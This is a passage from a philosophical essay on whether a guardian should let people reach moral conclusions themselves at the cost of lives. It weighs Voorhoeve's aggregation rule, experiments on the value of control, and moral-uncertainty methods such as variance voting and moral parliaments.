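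The weakness of pairwise comparison is that many smaller harms never add up. If losing the chance to reach a conclusion is slightly worse than breaking a finger, pairwise comparison requires the guardian to let a billion people each break a finger so that one author can think for herself. This is again fanatical deference, though the harms are broken fingers rather than deaths. Thomson's refusal to add up small gains has a similar weakness.

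Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) offers a compromise. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The guardian should ignore irrelevant claims, add up the rest, and favor the side with the larger total. Suppose the threshold for relevance is 5% of the strongest competing claim, a victim's claim to life has a strength of 100 (90 after allowing for the guardian's doubt), and an author's claim has a strength of 0.1.

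| | Authors' total | Victims' total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up every claim | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | Wait |
| Add up only relevant claims | 0 | 900,000 | Act |

The figures are invented, but they show that the rule for adding claims can matter as much as their strength. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the guardian would also act to save one victim.

Voorhoeve gives a reason for leaving out weak claims. Roughly, a person's claim is relevant if she may put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. She might be allowed to save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, but not to let the stranger die to avoid a headache. It is hard to believe that she could be allowed to let a stranger drown because rescuing him would take away her chance to work out a moral question for herself. By this test, people's claims to reach moral conclusions themselves are irrelevant when lives are at stake.

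This is one of the strongest arguments for acting in the waiting case, because it doesn't depend on an exact value for self-authorship. But for lesser harms, the guardian would again need an exchange rate. Suppose the practice broke arms instead of killing, and a claim to avoid a broken arm had a strength of 1. An author's claim of 0.1 would then be relevant, and ten million such claims would equal a million claims to avoid a broken arm, so the guardian would have to defend a rate of ten authors' claims per broken arm.

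### Objections to limiting addition

One objection to Voorhoeve's rule is that an option nobody chooses can affect the result. People's claims to reach moral conclusions themselves might be relevant when weighed against a broken arm, but become irrelevant when another option puts someone's life at risk. Voorhoeve accepts that a claim's relevance can depend on the available options. His critics find it irrational that adding an option should reverse someone's choice between two others.

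Risk causes more trouble. Suppose the practice picks its 10,000 victims at random from a billion beings. Over ten years, each being has a one in 100,000 chance of dying. If the guardian discounts each being's claim by that chance and by its own 90% confidence, the claim has a strength of only

100 × 0.9 / 100,000 = 0.0009.

An author's claim is now more than 100 times as strong as any potential victim's, so the victims' claims are irrelevant and the guardian should wait, even though the same number of victims will die. A defender can answer that the guardian should consider the claims of the people who will actually die, even if nobody knows who they are. But that would seem to rule out almost any activity that is certain to kill someone and gives everyone else only a small benefit. Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that most people reject this conclusion in the case of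 driving, because they accept speed limits that let some people die so that many others can travel faster.

If the guardian knows which beings the practice will kill, as it would if farmers bred them for slaughter, their claims don't shrink in this way. The losses to people who would otherwise reach the moral conclusion themselves may also vary more than the example assumes. If ending the practice would destroy someone's religious way of life, her claim might be strong enough to count against a death. The guardian would then have to compare the number of such people with the number of victims.

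### Is judgement enough?

Ellis dismissed the appeal to a wise person's judgement as bluff unless some considerations can settle the matter. Ross's followers can reply that many considerations often can. A person doesn't need a rate to see that saving a million lives matters more than sparing ten people a ban, or that a grazed knee doesn't justify overruling a nation. She can point to what each person would lose, whether they could recover it, and whether the guardian could prevent the harm less intrusively.

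She can also reason from one case to another. Suppose she thinks the guardian should act when there are ten million authors and waiting would lead to 5,000 expected deaths. She should then agree that it must act when there are eight million authors and waiting would lead to 9,000 expected deaths, unless the cases differ in some other relevant way. Her critics can therefore check whether her judgments are consistent, even if she never states a formula.

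But this method can't settle every case. Two people could agree about which facts matter, be perfectly consistent, and still choose different limits. English judges have a similar problem when they award damages for pain. They consult published ranges based on earlier awards. These ranges help them treat similar injuries alike, but don't prove that the pain of losing a leg is worth the amount awarded rather than half or twice as much.

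Ross is right that a formula wouldn't remove the need for judgement, since somebody has to choose its inputs. But a formula, like Zamir and Medina's threshold functions, would make those choices public. A guardian that relies on unaided judgement could give autonomy great weight when it doesn't want to act and very little when it does. Ross was mainly describing how people decide on their own duties. A guardian deciding for ten million authors, with victims who may be unable to object, has more reason to publish its comparisons and let others check them against its earlier decisions.

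## Deriving a rate from people's choices or from moral uncertainty

Two careful people can weigh the same facts and still choose different limits, so instead of relying on judgement, a guardian might measure what people give up in practice to decide things for themselves. Or it could accept that it doesn't know which moral view is right and combine the views, weighting each by how likely it is to be true.

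### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to separate the value of making a decision from the value of its outcome. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants choose between keeping control of a project and delegating it to a partner, and found the point at which each person was indifferent between the two. Later, each participant valued the gambles equivalent to those two options, with no decision attached. Anyone who valued the delegation gamble more than the control gamble must have been giving something up to stay in charge. A large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond any practical benefit.

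*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured a similar preference. Participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's answer to a different one. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, given what they believed about their chances. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves.

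A 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues describes an experiment with 108 participants. In the three main groups, participants looked at each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would answer it correctly. They then chose whether to earn $20 for a correct answer of their own or for a correct answer from their partner. Someone who chooses a 47% chance on her own answer over a 50% chance on her partner's gives up 60 cents of expected earnings. On average, participants would give up between 62 cents and $1.19 to rely on their own answers, depending on how the researchers estimated it. By the stricter method, 18 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a consistent rule would pay for control, six would pay to avoid it, and the other 45 would do neither.

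The price people paid for control also depended on whether they saw their own probability estimates. The main groups saw theirs while choosing and bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. A fourth group saw the questions but gave no estimates, and bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that people hesitate to pay for control when the numbers make the cost obvious. If so, it isn't clear whether a guardian should use the price people pay when the cost is obvious or the price they pay when it isn't.

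Even at the higher premium of $1.19 each, ten million people would pay a total of $11.9 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The ten million conclusions in the waiting case would therefore not justify accepting even one death. Waiting would break even at 9,000 expected deaths only if each person valued reaching the conclusion herself at about $11,700.

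Nobody should use this exchange rate, although it is a real one, because a quiz bet is a poor guide to what someone would pay to work out for herself whether she has been killing beings who matter. Better data would still leave two problems. First, if the people reaching the moral conclusion became twice as rich and would pay twice as much to reach it themselves, the guardian could accept twice as many deaths, although nothing had changed for the victims. Second, in the experiment, the person who keeps control also loses the money, while in the waiting case those people keep control and the victims die. What they would pay with their own money therefore doesn't measure what they may take from somebody else.

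People may also be satisfied with very little control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could adjust the result slightly. A guardian that only wanted to satisfy this preference could ban a practice and let people choose the date the ban began. They might feel much better about the ban, but they would understand no more about why the practice was wrong.

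### Asking people where the limit is

Other experiments vary the number of lives at stake, which is closer to what the guardian needs. In *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (2014), Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon gave people dilemmas in which killing one person would save a few others or several hundred. Participants accepted the killing more often when it saved hundreds. In *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Rules* (2006), Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon described a case in which killing one man would stop a virus from killing billions. Many participants thought killing him broke a moral rule but was the right thing to do, all things considered.

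Many people therefore seem to think roughly as threshold deontologists say they do, and Cook, who wanted to average people's considered judgements, could use such answers. But the dilemmas are about killing a bystander, so they are not evidence of a high threshold for stopping a killing.

There is also some recent evidence, though mixed, about whether people would want an AI system to make moral judgements for them. Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants and found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, 2025). Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. But Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly higher than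 advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist (*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 2025).

Neither result bears directly on how many deaths to accept. People who distrust the guardian may only think it is likely to be wrong, which is different from wanting to reach the answer themselves. If people would gladly hand the question over, the guardian takes away less control by deciding it for them, but they could still miss the chance to understand the answer, even if they don't mind.

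### Averaging over moral views

The other route starts from moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that someone who isn't sure which moral theory is true should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's *choiceworthiness* according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. To find the expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) and adds up the results.

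If a death is equally bad under all the guardian's theories, this method produces an exchange rate. The figures in the table are invented. The figure of 9,000 expected deaths is already adjusted for doubt about whether the victims count morally, so the credences here are only about how much self-authorship matters.

| How much ten million self-authored conclusions are worth | Credence | Contribution to the average |
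|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 |
| 5,000 deaths | 30% | 1,500 |
| 40,000 deaths | 20% | 8,000 |

The average is 9,500 deaths, or one for every 1,053 authors, so the guardian waits, even though it gives 80% credence to views on which it should act. Averaging is less arbitrary than picking 9,500 directly, because each row is a view somebody could argue for, and new arguments would change the credences.

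But most of the average comes from the view on which self-authorship is worth the most. Suppose the guardian is 99% sure that self-authorship has no value of its own, and has 1% credence in a view on which the ten million conclusions are worth a million deaths. That 1% credence adds 10,000 deaths to the average, so the guardian waits again.

A lexical view, on which no number of deaths outweighs self-authorship, takes this to the limit. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which gives lying a score of +9.99. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences, and the natural way to represent this is to score lying at minus infinity. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then

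0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞,

so Doug must let ten people die for the sake of a theory he thinks is almost certainly false. Reducing the 1% to one in a billion makes no difference. In the same way, a guardian with any credence at all in absolute priority for self-authorship would have to wait through any catastrophe.

The guardian should also have some credence in the opposite ranking, which puts the victims first, so waiting scores minus infinity too and the rule can't rank the options. Jacob Ross suggested that a reasonable person would have no more than an infinitesimal credence in such fanatical theories. MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident. If everyone whose judgement Doug respected came to accept absolutism after long reflection, he ought to take it more seriously, but he couldn't if his credence had started at zero.

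Their main reply is that ordinary uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody can completely rule out that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to cover both cases, but admit that nobody has found a satisfactory one. This is a fair defence of their theory against its rivals, but it doesn't help a guardian that has to decide now.

MacAskill and colleagues also point out that the result depends on where the two theories agree. The calculation above assumes that utilitarians and absolutists put the same value on saving a life. If they agree instead about how bad a lie is, the absolutist treats saving lives only as a tie-breaker, while for the utilitarian saving lives matters most. Doug should then lie if his credence in utilitarianism, measured in this way, is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues find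 this way of comparing the theories less natural, but think Doug should give it some credence. That may well save him from an absurd conclusion. But choosing where two theories agree means choosing an exchange rate between them, and the guardian was hoping to derive its rate from the theories.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Some theories may not have a common unit. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, while prioritarians give extra weight to people who have had less of it. Both think that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this agreement doesn't give a single exchange rate between their scales. Suppose a drug gives a dying person nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian,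 so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the drug is still worth 9 units to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

When moral theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each theory influence in proportion to a person's credence in it. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed doing this by treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that his method favours theories that sort everything into "permitted" and "forbidden". If the worst outcome under one theory is ten billion lives of agony, and the worst under another is breaking a rule against lying, then Lockhart's method, applied to every possible option, counts a single lie as equal to the ten billion lives. A woman with only 0.000001% credence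 in the rule would then have to tell a murderer the truth about where her family is.

They prefer *variance voting*, which instead gives every theory's scores the same spread. The guardian subtracts a theory's average score from its score for each option, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from the average. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that case. Theories with the same standard deviation therefore have equal influence.

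With only two options, the method picks the one with more total credence behind it. Any theory that ranks one option above the other gives them scores of +1 and −1, however large the difference between them. Suppose a guardian has 51% credence in a view on which only the victims matter, and 49% in one on which only self-authorship matters. Acting then scores 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and waiting scores −0.02, so the guardian acts, even if it would only prevent one grazed knee. If the credences were reversed, it would wait even if a billion victims would die.

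Adding a temporary suspension of the practice changes the result. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which six million people would reach the conclusion themselves if the killing continued and five million would during a ten-year suspension. Nobody would do so under a permanent ban, as in the original case.

| | Wait | Ban | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
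| Self-authored conclusions | 6 million | 0 | 5 million |
| Standardised score, victims' view (51%) | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Standardised score, authors' view (49%) | 0.89 | −1.40 | 0.51 |
| Combined score | −0.29 | −0.32 | 0.61 |

Suspension wins easily, and it would beat waiting as long as the guardian had more than about 15% credence in the victims' view. This is sensible, since a suspension fully satisfies the victims' view and mostly satisfies the authors' view. But the method now ranks waiting narrowly above the ban, when before it ranked the ban narrowly above waiting, even though neither option has changed. The combined scores would also be the same if the practice killed a million beings a year.

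### One spread for every decision

Those calculations use MacAskill and colleagues' *Narrow* version of the method, which equalises the theories within each decision. They tentatively prefer it, partly because a person can list the options in front of her. They accept that removing an option can reverse the ranking of the others, but aren't sure how serious an objection that is. On how strongly each theory favours an option, they answer that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake.

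That answer is reasonable when the guardian compares one theory with another, but much less satisfying for comparing a billion deaths with one grazed knee, because the deaths matter far more within the victims' view itself.

The *Broad* version deals with this by equalising the theories once, across all the decisions someone might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), although MacAskill and Ord are two of the three philosophers who defend the Narrow version in the book. One of their reasons is that any Narrow method of this type can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the method could combine goods with no common measure, such as people's wellbeing and the state of the environment.

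If it can, it should also work for deaths and self-authorship, and it then produces a constant exchange rate. Let p be the guardian's credence in the victims' view. Let σ_V be the standard deviation, across all decisions, of the number of deaths at stake, and σ_A the standard deviation of the number of self-authored conclusions at stake. The guardian waits when

H < A × [(1 − p) / p] × (σ_V / σ_A).

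Suppose p is 50%, σ_V is 1,000 deaths and σ_A is two million conclusions. The rate is then one death for every 2,000 authors, so the limit for ten million authors is 5,000 deaths, and the guardian acts.

This comes closer to a derived rate than anything else in the literature on moral uncertainty. Like any constant rate above zero, it passes the tests for fanatical deference and complete disregard of autonomy. But it depends on how much is at stake in other decisions. If those decisions involved wars and epidemics more often, σ_V might double to 2,000. The limit would then rise to 10,000 and the guardian would wait, although nothing had changed about the practice, its victims or the people reaching their own conclusions. A victim could fairly object to her death counting for less just because other people's decisions involve more deaths.

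Equal say treats *theories* even-handedly, but as the philosopher Andrew Sepielli points out, nobody can be unfair to a theory. The rate therefore doesn't follow from the reasons for valuing lives or self-authorship, so it isn't principled. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about earlier work with the same three philosophers, reports that their search for a principled method of this type failed "in a certain sense".

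### Bargaining between views

A *moral parliament* uses bargaining instead of a fixed rate. Bostrom sketched the idea in 2009, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Someone unsure between moral theories imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and trade votes. In Bostrom's version, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. This stops a bare majority from ignoring everyone else.

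Suppose the parliament has 51 delegates for the victims and 49 for the authors, and must vote on two practices. One will cause 9,000 expected deaths before people give it up, and the other will cause one grazed knee. In each case, ten million people will reach their own conclusion if the parliament doesn't intervene. Without a deal, the victims' delegates have a 51% chance of winning each vote, so they expect to prevent 4,590 deaths. The authors' delegates expect to win 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 of the two votes. If the authors' delegates give way on the deadly practice in exchange for winning the other vote, the victims' side prevents all 9,000 deaths and the authors' side wins one vote for certain. Both sides do better than they would expect to without the deal, so they agree to it.

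The guardian ends the killing and leaves people to work out the minor question themselves. That is plainly the right result, and nobody had to say how many conclusions people reach for themselves are worth a death. The delegates only had to know which question mattered more to their side. A lexical view with 1% credence has one delegate in a hundred, so it can't determine the outcome as it did in Doug's case.

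The deal depends on how many seats each side has. With 60 delegates, the authors' side would win an average of 1.2 of the two votes without a deal, so it would refuse to trade one vote for the other. The victims' delegates would then have to concede something on a third question. If there is no third question, or the guardian has left it off the agenda, the killing may continue.

In more formal theories of bargaining, the result also depends on what is assumed to happen if talks fail, so whoever sets that default largely decides the case. The mathematician John Nash's solution picks the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the practice continues when talks fail, the authors' side already has the outcome it wants most, which is waiting, and has no reason to accept an alternative. If a permanent ban takes effect instead,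 both sides can accept a suspension, because the victims' side loses nothing and the authors' side gains five million conclusions.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also reports that, unless one theory always determines the choice, no method that puts theories on a common scale and sums their scores can guarantee that adding an irrelevant option won't affect the choice. So a guardian can't expect a better scale alone to remove this problem from variance voting.

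A parliament is still a reasonable way to decide without a rate, especially for a guardian that faces many questions and can suspend a practice instead of banning it permanently. It is least useful for a single irreversible decision with nothing to trade, because the side with more seats then wins. The guardian also allots the seats according to its own credences. Most of the authors would give the victims' view hardly any seats, so they could reasonably ask how the guardian arrived at its numbers before accepting the result.
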